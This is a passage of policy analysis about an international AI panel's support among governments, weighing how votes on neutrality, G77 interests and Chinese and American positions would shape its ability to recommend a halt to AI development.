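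Defenders of neutrality tend to credit it with the other 117 votes. The June statements support this for India, Switzerland and Russia, which all stressed neutrality, but not for the G77 as a whole, which asked for recommendations and would presumably have backed a panel that made them. Developing countries had another reason to vote yes, since the panel gives them information about AI that they would otherwise have to get from the companies. And no government has yet had to give up anything to support the panel. If the panel published a conditional finding that embarrassed China or India, their reaction would be better evidence than any vote taken before it had written anything.

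On balance, the panel has more support to lose by calling for a halt than the American vote suggests, mainly because most governments want faster access to AI and less because they value neutrality. Losing China's support would matter most. A halt needs both the United States and China, and a call that also alienated China would leave the panel with no influence over either.

Much of this risk would disappear if governments asked for the advice first. The G77 has the votes to let the panel make recommendations when the mandate comes up in 2027, and its June statement suggests that it might want to. But it would probably want the panel to recommend cheaper access to AI before recommending a halt to any development.
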